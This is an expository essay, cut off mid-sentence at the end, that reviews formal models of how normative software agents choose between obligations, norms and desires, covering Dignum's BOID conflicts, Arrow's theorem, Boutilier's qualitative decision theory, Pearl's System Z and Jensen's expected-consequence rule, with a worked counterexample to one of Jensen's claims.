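No seller is the first choice of two sources, so the agent could try comparing the sellers in pairs. Amazon ranks above eBay in desires and obligations, eBay ranks above El Cheapo in obligations and norms, and El Cheapo ranks above Amazon in desires and norms. The majority preference is therefore circular, and every seller loses to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls this the "paradox of voting" and credits its discovery to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

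Voting in rounds would produce an arbitrary winner, because whichever seller enters last wins. If the agent compares Amazon with eBay and then puts the winner against El Cheapo, it buys from El Cheapo. If it starts with eBay and El Cheapo, it buys from Amazon. Awarding points for each rank produces a tie, because every seller comes first, second and third once each.

For such cases, Dignum and colleagues suggest a fixed order, for example obligations first, then norms, then desires. The agent then pays Amazon, although paying El Cheapo ranks higher under both its norms and its desires. It would still pay Amazon $40 if El Cheapo had found the book for $1, because it ignores its desires once the obligation ordering ranks one option highest.

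### Dictators and common scales

A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for merging orderings can meet a few reasonable conditions in every case. Arrow was writing about groups of people, but Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman showed in 1991 that the same obstacle arises when one agent merges several orderings of its own. In the usual version, the conditions are:

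- The rule always produces an ordering, never a cycle.
- If every source prefers one option to another, so does the merged ordering.
- The merged ranking of two options depends only on how the sources rank those two.
- No single source always gets its way.

The book example shows that the pairwise vote breaks the first of these conditions. Some mergers are still possible under the theorem, because some sets of orderings are compatible. But a designer who can't predict which conflicts an agent will face has to give up one of the conditions.

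According to Dignum and colleagues (2002), people often give up the last one and let a single source dominate. A "dutiful" agent follows its obligations, a "social" agent follows norms and a "hedonistic" agent follows its desires. (BOID uses "social" differently, for agents that put obligations before desires.) This again creates a fixed priority, with the same rigidity.

They also consider putting all three orderings on a common numerical scale. This avoids Arrow's result because numbers show how much better one situation is than another, and a ranking does not. A very desirable outcome can then outweigh a minor violation. In the book example, let r be the dollar value of the damage to the agent's reputation on eBay, and h that of the hassle with El Cheapo. The total costs are:

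- Amazon: 40 + r + h
- eBay: 45 + h
- El Cheapo: 38 + r

El Cheapo is always cheaper than Amazon, and cheaper than eBay unless r exceeds h by more than $7. So an agent that cares only about these costs would never choose Amazon, but the agent with obligations initially chooses it.

Dignum and colleagues object that a common scale gives each preference a fixed weight, whereas its importance should depend on the situation. Ten dollars matters less to someone with a high income, and an obligation matters more if it is to someone the agent knows and trusts. The 2000 paper contains a similar objection to static utility functions, which can't easily allow for breaking a norm against deleting files when a file contains a virus.

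This is a good objection to fixed weights, but not to using numbers at all. A designer can assign values to complete situations, including the agent's income or the virus, so that the value of $10 changes with the rest of the situation. Choosing the numbers is harder, because somebody has to decide how many dollars a good reputation on eBay is worth, and the agent's choice may depend on the answer.

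### Where the orderings come from, and what follows from each choice

Rankings without numbers have a similar problem. *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2013) criticises the 2000 paper for resolving conflicts with static preference orders. It acknowledges the earlier paper's suggestion that these orders could reflect the social benefit of norms and the costs of fulfilling or violating obligations, but points out that the earlier paper doesn't explain how to compute them. The 2000 paper acknowledges that it offers no complete solution, and it assumes that norms and obligations are fixed in advance.

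The word "static" fits the 2002 paper less well, because an agent's desires there can rank the worlds differently as its state changes. But the complaint about computation applies to both. The 2002 paper assigns each world a social worth and a cost of punishment but gives no method for an agent to find either. In the book example, the desire ordering follows from the prices, but the norm ordering needs an assumption about El Cheapo and Amazon, without which there might be no cycle.

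Dignum and colleagues (2002) also admit that an agent with a fixed order ignores differences in consequences. They suggest it could instead work out the state that each choice would lead to and compare the states' "scores". For example, if it pays only El Cheapo, it gets the lowest price but also a cancellation fee and a bad reputation on eBay. They describe only this case and do not explain how to calculate a score. As Jensen notes, they do not investigate the idea further.

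The book example shows why consequences matter. If Amazon waived the $10 fee for a regular customer, El Cheapo would cost $28, eBay $35 and Amazon $40. Paying eBay would leave the agent with only the hassle from El Cheapo, so the obligation ordering would put eBay first, El Cheapo second and Amazon last. With the norms unchanged, eBay would beat Amazon unanimously and El Cheapo by two votes to one, so the cycle would disappear.

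At the end of the paper, the agent persuades Amazon to waive the fee. It then offers to pay eBay, discovers that the listing misdescribed the book, cancels the bid and orders from El Cheapo, satisfying all its norms, obligations and desires. None of the merging rules would have led it to ask Amazon about the fee, because they only rank options the agent already has. Looking at consequences gave it a reason to ask. Without such luck, the agent still has to decide whether getting a cheap book and a bad reputation is better than getting an expensive book and avoiding the bad reputation, which requires a ranking of whole outcomes.

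## How can an agent rank outcomes without probabilities and utilities?

The standard method in decision theory is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each outcome a utility, which measures how good it is, and a probability under each action. For each action, it multiplies the two numbers for every outcome and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose there is a 40% chance of rain, and an agent values a dry day without an umbrella at 10, a rainy day with one at 6, a dry day with one at 4, and a rainy day without one at 0. Taking the umbrella scores 4.8 and leaving it scores 6, so the agent leaves it. If the agent valued the two middle outcomes at 9 and 8 instead, it would still rank the four outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would score 8.4 and the agent would take it.

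The choice therefore depends on the exact numbers, which are hard to get. An agent that acts for a user needs the user's utilities, and the usual way to measure them is to ask which gambles the user would exchange for which outcomes. Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, points out that this takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds, and each new basic statement doubles the number of worlds. The user might also be unable to answer many of the questions. Boutilier accepts that fields like medical decision making need such methods, but thinks that agents can often decide well enough without them.

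A designer could give an agent a plain goal instead of probabilities and utilities, but Wellman and Doyle (1991) argue in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that such goals are an insufficient basis for choosing actions. For example, a robot with the goal of delivering parts A and B by five o'clock might be unable to find part B. It could then deliver A alone, look for substitutes or wait until next week, but the goal doesn't rank these options.

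Boutilier's logic, QDT, is a middle option between these two. It uses rankings of outcomes and derives goals from statements that people make easily, such as "I prefer tea when it rains" and "it usually rains when it is overcast". A shorter version, *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory*, appeared in the same year.

### Two rankings of the same worlds

A QDT model has four parts, written M = (W, ≤P, ≤N, φ). W is a set of possible worlds, and φ specifies which basic statements are true in each one. The ordering ≤P ranks these worlds by preference, and ≤N ranks the same worlds by normality. The two orderings are otherwise independent. w ≤P v means that w is at least as preferred as v, so the "smaller" world is the better one. w ≤N v means that w is at least as normal as v.

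Boutilier's umbrella example has three basic statements: it is cloudy, it will rain, and the agent has an umbrella. It never rains from a clear sky, which leaves six worlds. The agent does not care about clouds in themselves, so its preferences have four levels:

| Preference | World |
|---|---|
| First | No rain, no umbrella |
| Second | Rain, umbrella |
| Third | No rain, umbrella |
| Fourth | Rain, no umbrella |

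Four definitions connect statements to these orderings. In the formulas, minP(A) is the set of the most preferred worlds in which A is true, minN(A) is the set of the most normal worlds in which A is true, ‖B‖ is the set of all worlds in which B is true, and ¬ means "not".

- **Ideally B given A**, or I(B | A): B is true in all the most preferred worlds in which A is true. In symbols, minP(A) ⊆ ‖B‖. Here, an umbrella is ideal given rain.
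- **B is tolerable given A**, or T(B | A): it is not the case that ideally ¬B given A, so B is true in at least one of the most preferred A-worlds. In symbols, T(B | A) = ¬I(¬B | A). Clouds are tolerable given no rain, and so is a clear sky, because the best dry worlds include one of each.
- **A is at least as preferred as B**, or A ≤P B: the best A-worlds are at least as good as the best B-worlds. More exactly, for every B-world there is an A-world that is at least as preferred.
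- **Normally B if A**, or A ⇒ B: B is true in all the most normal worlds in which A is true. In symbols, minN(A) ⊆ ‖B‖.

If there are infinitely many worlds, there may be no best A-world, because every A-world may have a better one. Boutilier's full definition of I(B | A) covers this case by requiring either that A is impossible or that B is true in some A-world and in every A-world at least as good as that one.

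Boutilier's preference ordering can also represent a moral or legal code instead of anyone's desires, and I(B | A) then means that B ought to hold if A does. In Prohairetic Deontic Logic, an obligation must meet two conditions, one of which is the condition for I(B | A).

Relative preference compares only the best worlds. In the umbrella example, "no umbrella" is preferred to "umbrella" because the best world has no umbrella, even though the worst world has none either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes getting from a ranking of worlds to a ranking of statements as a "lifting problem" with several solutions. A stricter solution prefers A to B only if every world where A is true is at least as good as every world where B is true. Boutilier similarly defines a strict preference for wishes that should be met no matter what, such as on-time delivery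 to a certain customer. Every world where the delivery is on time then ranks above every world where it is late.

### Exceptions and known facts

Suppose a user says "ideally, no umbrella" and "if it rains, ideally an umbrella". We can write these as I(¬U) and I(U | R), where U is "umbrella" and R is "rain". The two statements are compatible because the best worlds overall can differ from the best rainy worlds. As in the asparagus example, they also imply that the exceptional situation is not ideal, so ideally it does not rain.

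Exceptions can have their own exceptions. If the user drives to work (D), they do not want an umbrella even in the rain, which is written I(¬U | R ∧ D), where ∧ means "and". By the same reasoning, the three statements together imply that ideally the user walks when it rains. Boutilier notes that a user who would rather drive must therefore replace I(U | R) with the statement that they want an umbrella if it rains and they are not driving.

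However, people who prefer driving still say "I want my umbrella if it's raining" without sounding contradictory. They may know that they usually can't drive, and leave this out because it is understood. Boutilier calls this kind of preference an expected preference, since it accounts for what is likely in the situation. An agent that mistakes it for an ideal preference would conclude that its user likes walking in the rain.

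A known fact does not by itself turn a conditional preference into an unconditional one. Suppose it is raining and, given rain, the agent ideally has an umbrella. It does not follow that the agent ideally has an umbrella, because the best worlds overall are still dry ones without umbrellas. The inference from I(B | A) and A to I(B) is called "factual detachment", and it is invalid in this logic. The philosophers Barry Loewer and Marvin Belzer objected that, without it, a logic of this type cannot express what somebody actually ought to do.

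Boutilier omits factual detachment because it would make exceptions impossible. If rain and I(U | R) were enough to conclude that the agent should have an umbrella, then rain, driving and I(¬U | R ∧ D) would be enough to conclude that it should not. An agent driving in the rain would reach both conclusions. Boutilier instead conditions on the agent's entire knowledge base, KB. The agent actually prefers α if I(α | KB), meaning that α is true in all the best worlds that fit its knowledge.

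This also works for contrary-to-duty obligations, like the one to paint the fence white. In an example from Loewer and Belzer, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call to say she is coming, and if she doesn't, she ought not to call. Ideally, Arabella buys the ticket and calls. But she does not buy it, and in the best worlds where she has no ticket, she does not call. So given that she has no ticket, she should not call.

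### From beliefs to goals

An agent that knows only that it is cloudy still gets bad advice from I(α | KB). The best cloudy worlds are dry, so it leaves its umbrella at home, even if it usually rains when it is cloudy. Boutilier therefore uses the normality ordering before the preference ordering:

1. The agent starts with the facts it knows, KB.
2. It adds everything that is normally true given those facts. The result is the default closure of its beliefs, Cl(KB) = {α : KB ⇒ α}.
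3. From this closure, it keeps only the statements that it cannot influence, UI(KB).
4. It finds the most preferred worlds in which all the statements in UI(KB) are true. Its goals are the controllable statements that are true in all of these worlds.

α is a goal if α is controllable and I(α | UI(KB)). In the umbrella example, the agent knows that it is cloudy and concludes by default that it will rain. It can influence neither, so it looks for the best world with clouds and rain. It has an umbrella in that world, so its goal is to have one. If it then learns that it will not rain, it withdraws the default conclusion, and its goal becomes leaving the umbrella at home.

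Step 4 mentions controllable statements because it would be unreasonable to give an agent the goal of stopping the rain. Boutilier divides the basic statements into those that the agent can make true or false by acting, such as having an umbrella, and those that it cannot, such as rain. A compound statement is controllable if the agent can make it either true or false, whatever the facts outside its control. It is influenceable if the agent can do this in at least some circumstances, and uninfluenceable otherwise. For example, "there is coffee or it is raining" is influenceable but not controllable. On a rainy day it is true whatever the agent does, but on a dry day the agent can make it true or false by choosing whether to make coffee.

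### The robot that brings tea or coffee

Boutilier's second example shows why step 3 removes the facts that an agent can change. A robot prepares an office before its owner arrives. It can bring coffee, bring tea, and turn the thermostat up or down. When it rains, the owner prefers tea and a high thermostat, and otherwise coffee and a low thermostat. The drink matters more than the temperature, and bringing both drinks satisfies a wish for either:

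| Preference | If it rains | If it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| First | Tea, thermostat high | Coffee, thermostat low |
| Second | Tea, thermostat low | Coffee, thermostat high |
| Third | No tea, thermostat high | No coffee, thermostat low |
| Fourth | No tea, thermostat low | No coffee, thermostat high |

The robot knows that it is overcast, the thermostat is low, and there is no coffee or tea. The robot also expects rain, because it normally rains when it is overcast.

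Suppose the robot skipped step 3 and looked for the best worlds that fit all these beliefs. The beliefs settle all five basic statements, so the only world that fits is the present one, with rain, no drinks and a low thermostat. This world is at the bottom of the ranking, but it is also the best world that fits because it is the only one. The robot would conclude that ideally there is no tea and the thermostat stays low, and it would do nothing. The logic makes I(α | α) true for every α, so any fact the agent holds fixed counts as ideal given that fact.

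With step 3, the robot keeps only the overcast sky and the rain. In the best worlds with both, there is tea and the thermostat is high, so the robot makes tea and turns up the heating.

Before step 2, the robot should not discard the facts it can change, because they may be clues to facts it cannot change. Boutilier gives a variant in which an overcast sky normally means rain only if the thermostat is high, since the owner may have turned it up the night before, expecting rain. The robot needs the thermostat setting to predict the weather, but it can ignore the setting when it chooses what to do. It must treat the setting only as evidence, because turning the thermostat up does not cause rain.

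A goal is whatever is true in all the best worlds, so if they all contain tea, "there is tea or coffee" is also a goal, and bringing only coffee would achieve it. Boutilier's *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* discusses a more alarming example, in which an obligation to help someone implies an obligation to help or kill them. Boutilier treats goals as necessary conditions and looks separately for a set of actions sufficient to guarantee one of the best worlds the agent can reach. Tea and a high thermostat are sufficient, but coffee alone is not.

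The robot derives its goals before it plans in detail. It assumes that it can control the drinks and the thermostat independently. If planning later shows that it can't achieve two goals together, it must derive new goals that take this into account. Boutilier admits that this model of action is simple, since each action changes only one basic statement.

The procedure also treats default conclusions as certain once the agent has drawn them, which is dangerous when deciding, for example, whether to run across a freeway. If the agent has no idea whether it will rain, it leaves its umbrella at home unless it adopts a more cautious strategy, which Boutilier also describes.

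### Completing a ranking with System Z

In practice, users state only a few preferences, and many different rankings are compatible with them. Suppose a robot's only instruction is that blemished parts should ideally be painted. If it has a blemished part, it can conclude that it should paint the part. If it then learns that the part is going to a certain warehouse, it can no longer prove this, because conditional preferences allow exceptions and parts for this warehouse might be an exception. Similarly, if the robot has to move equipment to one of three places before it can paint, it can't prove that any of the three is tolerable.

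System Z, which Judea Pearl published in 1990 as a method for reasoning with defaults, fills these gaps. Boutilier applies it to preferences by assuming that every world is as preferred as the stated preferences allow. Each preference is a rule with a condition and a conclusion, and a world breaks a rule if the condition is true there and the conclusion is false. The method has three steps:

1. Find each rule for which there is a world where its condition and conclusion are both true and no rule in the set is broken. These rules get rank 0.
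2. Remove them and repeat step 1 with the remaining rules, which get rank 1, then rank 2, and so on.
3. Give rank 0 to every world that breaks no rules. The rank of any other world is one more than the highest rank among the rules it breaks. The worlds with the lowest rank are the most preferred.

The user's first two statements about umbrellas give the rules "no umbrella" and "if it rains, umbrella". "No umbrella" gets rank 0, because a dry day without an umbrella satisfies it and breaks neither rule. The second rule does not get rank 0, because any world with rain and an umbrella breaks the first rule. It gets rank 1 once the first rule is removed.

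| World | Highest-ranked rule it breaks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| No rain, no umbrella | None | 0 |
| Rain, umbrella | "No umbrella" (rank 0) | 1 |
| No rain, umbrella | "No umbrella" (rank 0) | 1 |
| Rain, no umbrella | "If it rains, umbrella" (rank 1) | 2 |

This is the earlier preference ordering with the two middle levels tied, because neither rule compares an umbrella in the rain with one on a dry day. The more specific rule got the higher rank automatically, whereas in BOID a designer has to choose the priority of each rule. In the painting example, only worlds with an unpainted blemished part rank below the rest. The warehouse therefore makes no difference, and all three places for the equipment are tolerable. The same method can complete a normality ordering from a list of defaults.

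Sek-Wah Tan and Pearl argue that an outcome nobody has mentioned should instead count as neutral. Boutilier replies that a ranking has no neutral point, because it only makes an outcome better or worse than other outcomes. He adds that any other assumption would make the agent pursue things that nobody asked for. For example, a ranking that placed one location for the equipment below the other two would force the robot to avoid that location for no reason.

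A more serious weakness is that System Z does not count broken rules. Suppose an employee has two unrelated duties, to lock the door and to file a report. Both rules get rank 0, so any world that breaks one or both gets rank 1. Once the employee has left the door unlocked, the ranking gives no reason to file the report. Boutilier mentions modified systems that count violations, and an agent with several norms would probably need one.

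### Goals that hold "all else equal"

Wellman and Doyle define goals differently. In Boutilier's summary, P is a goal if, all else being equal, any situation in which P is true is better than one in which P is false. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) presents such comparisons as a way to express general patterns of preference, which requires a language that can refer to whole classes of outcomes.

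This approach needs no normality ordering. If Q is a goal given P, and the agent knows P, then making Q true is guaranteed to be better than leaving it false, whatever else is true. In Boutilier's approach, achieving a goal is guaranteed to improve things only if all else is normal.

But few goals meet such a strict condition. Neither taking nor leaving the umbrella is a goal, because taking it is worse on dry days and leaving it is worse in the rain. "No rain" is not a goal either, because an agent carrying its umbrella ranks rain second and a dry day third. Taking the umbrella is a goal given rain, but if the designer adds driving to the example, the condition has to become "rain and not driving". Boutilier notes that even "thou shalt not kill" has exceptions, such as self-defence, and the designer would have to write all of them into the goal. An agent that does not know whether it will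 rain also cannot use these goals to decide whether to take its umbrella.

The idea is still used despite these limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the basis of conditional preference networks (CP-nets), a visual language for preferences that balances expressive power with efficient computation.

### Surprise and utility on a common scale

Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, keeps expected utility but replaces exact numbers with orders of magnitude. He interprets "you ought to do A if C" as meaning that, once you observe C, the expected utility of doing A is much higher than that of not doing it. To work this out, an agent needs three inputs:

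- **A surprise ranking**, κ, which gives each world a whole number. Serious possibilities get 0 and more surprising worlds get higher numbers. A world with surprise κ has a probability of roughly ε^κ, where ε (epsilon) is a very small number.
- **A utility ranking**, μ, which is 0 for bearable worlds, positive for desirable ones and negative for undesirable ones. A rank of +i or −i stands for a utility of roughly +1/εⁱ or −1/εⁱ.
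- **A causal network**, which is a diagram of which facts directly cause which others. The agent needs it because acting and observing have different implications. Finding the ground wet may be a sign of rain, but watering the ground is not.

Multiplying probability by utility gives 1/ε^(i−κ), so each degree of surprise cancels one degree of utility. A disaster of rank −2 counts as −1 if its surprise is 1, and no longer counts if its surprise is 2. The agent subtracts the largest remaining loss from the largest remaining gain. If the two are equal and above zero, the result is ambiguous, because the agent could have a great success or a terrible disaster. Pearl suggests that a cautious agent could treat such cases as bad.

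In Pearl's version of the umbrella example, being in the rain without an umbrella has a utility of −1 and every other world has 0. When it is cloudy, rain is a serious possibility, with a surprise of 0. If the agent leaves having an umbrella to chance, the expected utility has rank −1. If it takes one, the rank is 0, so it ought to take one. Pearl's agent can reach this conclusion without believing that clouds normally bring rain. Boutilier's agent, given the same information, would leave its umbrella at home, because without that default it plans for the best cloudy world, which is dry.

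Pearl's criterion also produces some useless advice, such as "if it is cloudy and you don't have an umbrella, you ought to stop the rain", because neither ranking includes what the agent can control. Pearl would add this information to the causal network, for example by making an action ineffective until the agent meets an undesirable precondition. Boutilier's division between controllable and uncontrollable statements serves the same purpose more simply.

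The main drawback of Pearl's method is that surprise and utility must share the same unit, ε. Boutilier objects that this demands more of the user and that the system is not truly qualitative. Boutilier's agent can use a statement that getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella on a dry day. For Pearl's agent, the user must also specify how many degrees worse it is, and whether one degree of surprise is enough to make getting wet not worth worrying about.

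## How does an agent choose by expected consequences?

Boutilier's agent works out its own goals by looking for the best worlds it can reach, but an agent in an organisation usually starts with a list of candidate goals, such as what its employer requires, what a colleague asks for, and what it wants itself. Jensen uses Boutilier's two rankings to choose from such a list, according to what the agent expects to happen if it acts on each goal.

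The model has four parts, written (M, F, C, B):

- **M** is one of Boutilier's models, with its preference and normality orderings.
- **F** is the set of influences the agent is considering.
- **C** is the set of controllable propositions, including those the agent can change only indirectly.
- **B** is the belief base, which contains the statements the agent currently believes.

In an earlier version, *Organization-Oriented Programming in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jensen, 2012) kept desires and obligations in separate sets and joined them at decision time. The final version has only F.

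The agent decides in four steps:

1. For each influence x, it works out the expected consequences, EC(x).
2. It collects the influences it prefers most in a set called Pref.
3. It collects the influences with the most tolerable expected consequences in a set called Tol.
4. It chooses an influence that is in both sets. If there is none, it chooses one from Tol.

### Working out what would follow

To find EC(x), the agent supposes that x is true. It adds x to a copy of its beliefs and looks at the most normal worlds in which the new beliefs hold. A controllable proposition is an expected consequence if it is true in all of these worlds, and its negation is one if it is false in all of them. EC(x) joins all the expected consequences with "and". In symbols, where C′ contains every controllable proposition and its negation:

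EC(x) = the conjunction of all c in C′ such that B ∔ x ⇒ c

Here ⇒ means "normally" in Boutilier's sense, and B ∔ x stands for the agent's beliefs after it revises them to include x. If the agent expects no consequences, EC(x) is ⊤, the statement that is always true. The agent revises a copy of its beliefs because it is only considering x, and its real beliefs should not change if it decides against x.

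Jensen takes the method for adding x from a theory of belief change that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The theory's simpler operation, expansion, adds x to the agent's beliefs along with everything that follows logically. This works if x is consistent with the existing beliefs. If x contradicts them, the agent needs revision, which first removes just enough old beliefs to make the rest consistent with x. When there is no contradiction, revision and expansion give the same result.

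Revision is often needed because agents mostly consider making something true that is currently false. For example, an agent thinking about paying a bill believes that it has not paid. In the 2012 version, Jensen combined x with the agent's beliefs. But there is no world in which the agent has both paid and not paid, and Boutilier's "normally" makes every conclusion true when the condition is impossible, so the agent would expect both a fine and no fine. With revision, the agent drops the belief that it has not paid before it looks for consequences.

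Sometimes several changes to an agent's beliefs are equally small. Suppose an agent believes that it has no cash and that the café takes only cash, and it considers buying a coffee there. It has to give up one of these beliefs, and what it expects to happen depends on which one it gives up. Jensen leaves open how it should choose.

Agents with different beliefs can expect different consequences from the same influence. In Jensen's abstract example, the influence a normally leads to b if x is true, and to c if x is false. EC(a) is b if the agent believes x is true, and c if it believes x is false.

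The belief base can also cause the agent to miss a consequence. Statements in this model don't specify a time, so "I have no fine" means the same thing before and after the agent acts. Suppose an agent that has not yet been fined believes "I have no fine" and considers not paying the bill. This belief is consistent with not paying, so revision keeps it. EC(not paying) then includes "no fine", even if everyone who fails to pay gets one. Jensen's example avoids this problem because its only belief is about the weather.

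Boutilier's procedure prevents this by removing the facts an agent can influence before searching for the best worlds. A designer could also remove these facts from the copy of the beliefs, though the agent may then lose clues about facts it can't influence. Or the designer could use dated statements, such as "I get a fine by the end of the month".

Another problem is that revision treats taking an action like learning a fact. In a variant of Boutilier's office example, a high thermostat under an overcast sky is a sign of rain. Suppose the robot sees an overcast sky and considers turning up the thermostat itself. Its revised beliefs include a high thermostat, so the most normal worlds are rainy. Rain does not count as a consequence because it is not controllable. But if rain normally leaves the hallway wet and the robot can mop it, the wet hallway is controllable and counts as an expected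 consequence of turning up the heating. Pearl's method uses a causal network to avoid such mistakes, and Jensen's method has no equivalent.

### Preferred influences and tolerable consequences

The definition of Pref uses Boutilier's relative preference, which compares the best worlds in which each statement is true:

Pref = {x ∈ F : x ≤P y for every other y ∈ F}

Before applying this definition, Jensen discards all the worlds that contradict the agent's beliefs, although the definition itself does not mention beliefs. Without this step, an agent that knew it was raining would still prefer to leave its umbrella at home, because the best of all the worlds is a dry one.

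Jensen applies a weaker test to consequences because they are side effects. An agent that goes to the dentist wants healthy teeth but only has to tolerate the pain. Anything an agent prefers is also tolerable to it, but an agent can tolerate things it does not prefer.

The test uses Boutilier's notion of "tolerable", so a consequence only has to be true in at least one of the best worlds. Suppose the agent normally meets a neighbour on the way to the dentist but does not care either way. The meeting then happens in only some of the best worlds, which makes it tolerable but not ideal, so it does not count against the trip.

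To compare the consequences of two influences, Jensen defines relative tolerance. Given a condition γ (gamma), a statement A is at least as tolerable as B in either of these cases:

- A is tolerable given γ and B is not.
- A and B are both tolerable given γ, or neither is, and A is at least as preferred as B.

In symbols, this is A ≤T(γ) B. When the agent compares the influences x and y, the condition is "x or y", written x ∨ y. The definition of Tol is therefore:

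Tol = {x ∈ F : EC(x) ≤T(x∨y) EC(y) for every other y ∈ F}

The comparison also works when neither statement is tolerable. So if everything the agent could do has intolerable consequences, Tol contains the influences whose consequences are least bad.

Jensen regards an influence with no expected consequences as tolerable because the agent does not expect anything to come of it. Formally, EC(x) is then ⊤, which is true in every world. This makes it tolerable whenever "x or y" is possible, and at least as preferred as any other statement, so the influence is always in Tol. If a stranger asks an agent to carry a sealed parcel across a border, and the agent has no idea what would happen if it did, then by this definition no alternative has more tolerable consequences, and the agent's ignorance counts in favour of carrying the parcel.

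### How a sanction enters the calculation

Jensen's model represents a sanction through the normality ordering, which ranks worlds where the agent breaks a norm and is punished as more normal than worlds where it breaks the norm and is not punished. The preference ordering separately records how much the agent minds the punishment. The model does not represent organisations, norms or penalties explicitly.

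In the unpaid bill example, the agent has an obligation to pay, a desire to keep its money, and no beliefs that affect the choice. As before, it would most like to keep its money without a fine, but it would rather pay than get the fine it expects for not paying.

| | Pay | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| Expected consequence | No fine | Fine |
| Rank of its best world | Second | First |
| In Pref? | No | Yes |
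| In Tol? | Yes | No |

Keeping the money is the only influence in Pref, because the agent keeps it in the best world overall. To find Tol, the agent uses the condition "I pay or I keep the money". This condition is always true, so the agent judges tolerance by the best world overall. There is no fine in that world, so "no fine" is tolerable and "fine" is not. Pref and Tol do not overlap, so the agent chooses from Tol and pays.

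If the creditor stops fining people, the most normal world without payment becomes the one without a fine. Both influences then have the same expected consequence, "no fine", so both are in Tol. Only keeping the money is in Pref, so the agent keeps its money. Its decision changes even though nobody changed its preferences or told it that the obligation now matters less. In the simplest version of BOID, a social agent would have paid in both situations and a selfish one in neither.

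The agent accounts for other effects in the same way. If refusing a colleague's request normally gives the agent a bad reputation, worlds where it refuses and gets a bad reputation are more normal than worlds where it refuses and does not. The organisation doesn't need a rule that specifies this penalty.

### Four ways to combine the two sets

Jensen considers four rules for making a decision from Pref and Tol. In the example with the fine, they lead to different results:

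| Rule | How the agent chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference first | From Pref, using Tol to break ties | Keeps the money and expects a fine |
| Tolerance first | From Tol, using Pref to break ties | Pays |
| Union | From everything in either set | Could do either |
| Overlap | From what is in both sets, or from Tol if nothing is | Pays |

The preference-first rule is risky because an agent with a single favourite influence never checks that influence's consequences. Jensen objects that the first two rules consider preference and tolerance together only in some cases. The union offers the agent influences that it prefers but whose consequences may be intolerable, along with influences that are tolerable but unwanted, and gives it no means of choosing between them.

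He therefore defines the decision set, Dec, as Tol ∩ Pref, the influences that are in both sets. If this intersection is empty, Dec is Tol. He defends this fallback as the safest option, since the agent may not get what it most wants but at least avoids an intolerable state. The fallback works only if at least one influence has tolerable consequences.

Jensen's own rule in 2012 put preference first, and Jensen still presented it at a workshop in May 2013. Alice's case does not show the rule's weakness, because when it is not snowing she has no preference between working and not working, so tolerance decides even under this rule. An agent with a clear preference for keeping its money would have ignored the fine.

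The final rule is closer to tolerance first than Jensen's argument suggests, because the agent always chooses from Tol. If Tol has one member, the agent chooses it whether or not it is in Pref. If Tol has several, the agent uses Pref to narrow them down where possible. Tolerance first works the same way, so Jensen's objection that it does not always take both measures into account also applies to his own rule.

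The two rules differ only when Tol has several members and none of them is in Pref. Suppose an agent would most like to skip a meeting, but skipping would get it a formal warning. Attending in person and attending by video have equally tolerable consequences. The agent prefers video, but neither option is in Pref because skipping ranks above both. An agent that puts tolerance first would break the tie by preference and attend by video. Under Jensen's rule, Dec contains both options and the agent picks one arbitrarily.

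Each influence also has to be a single basic statement or its negation. Al's best option may be to skip Bob's task and tell him so, but F can't contain this combination as one influence. Al would have to evaluate the two actions separately, even though each affects how acceptable the other is. *On Programming Organization-Aware Agents* (Jensen, 2013) lists more expressive objectives and consequences as future work, along with decisions that involve several agents.

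### Does the agent always reach a decision?

Jensen claims that Dec is never empty if the agent has at least one influence. This guarantee would be useful because an agent could run the procedure in any situation, including when nothing conflicts.

The claim is easy to check when the agent has only one influence, because nothing competes with it. It is also easy to check when Pref and Tol overlap, because Dec is then the overlap. In the remaining case Dec is Tol, so Jensen has to show that Tol is not empty. He first proves that any two statements are comparable, meaning that if A is not at least as tolerable as B given some condition, then B is at least as tolerable as A given the same condition. He then argues that if some influence x is not in Tol, another influence y must have more tolerable consequences, and so y is in Tol.

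This is correct with two influences, but with three, y may beat x and still lose to a third influence z, and Tol only accepts influences that lose to nothing. The proof needs transitivity, which would guarantee that if z beats y and y beats x, then x can't beat z. Being able to compare every pair is not enough, since the agent could do that in the example with the three booksellers, and each seller still lost to another.

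A similar cycle can arise here. Suppose an agent has three influences, a, b and c, with the expected consequences EC(a) = p, EC(b) = q and EC(c) = r. For example, the most normal worlds could be all those in which a comes with p, b comes with q, and c comes with r. The agent has no relevant beliefs, and it ranks the worlds like this:

| Preference | World |
|---|---|
| First | Only a and q are true |
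| Second | Only a and p are true |
| Third | Only b and r are true |
| Below these | All other worlds |

Applying Jensen's definitions to each pair gives the following results:

| Pair | Best world where either is true | Tolerable consequences | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | First | q, but not p | b |
| b and c | Third | r, but not q | c |
| a and c | First | Neither p nor r | a |

In the last pair, neither consequence is tolerable, so the agent compares the best world for each. The best world with p ranks second and the best world with r ranks third, so a wins. Each influence therefore loses to another. Tol is empty, so Dec is empty too, and the agent has no decision.

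The cycle arises because the condition changes from pair to pair. When the agent compares b with a, it judges q by the best world where a or b is true, but when it compares b with c, it uses the best world where b or c is true. Jensen's result about pairs covers only comparisons under the same condition.

The agent most prefers a world that combines a with q, although it expects q from b and not from a. These preferences are odd, but an agent can want the benefit of one action while doing another, and neither ordering constrains the other.

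### Does an influence count as its own consequence?

The cycle depends on EC(a) being p alone, but by Jensen's definition it should be "a and p". If a is controllable, it is one of the potential consequences, and it is true in every world where the agent's revised beliefs include a. But in Jensen's abstract example, EC(a) is just b. The example would fit the definition if a were not controllable, but then the agent could not choose to bring a about. Jensen also leaves the influence out of the expected consequences when he works through Alice's case.

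If EC(x) does include x, Jensen's claim is true for any finite number of influences. Every world in which EC(x) holds is then also a world in which "x or y" holds, and the same goes for EC(y). This leaves three possibilities when the agent compares x with y:

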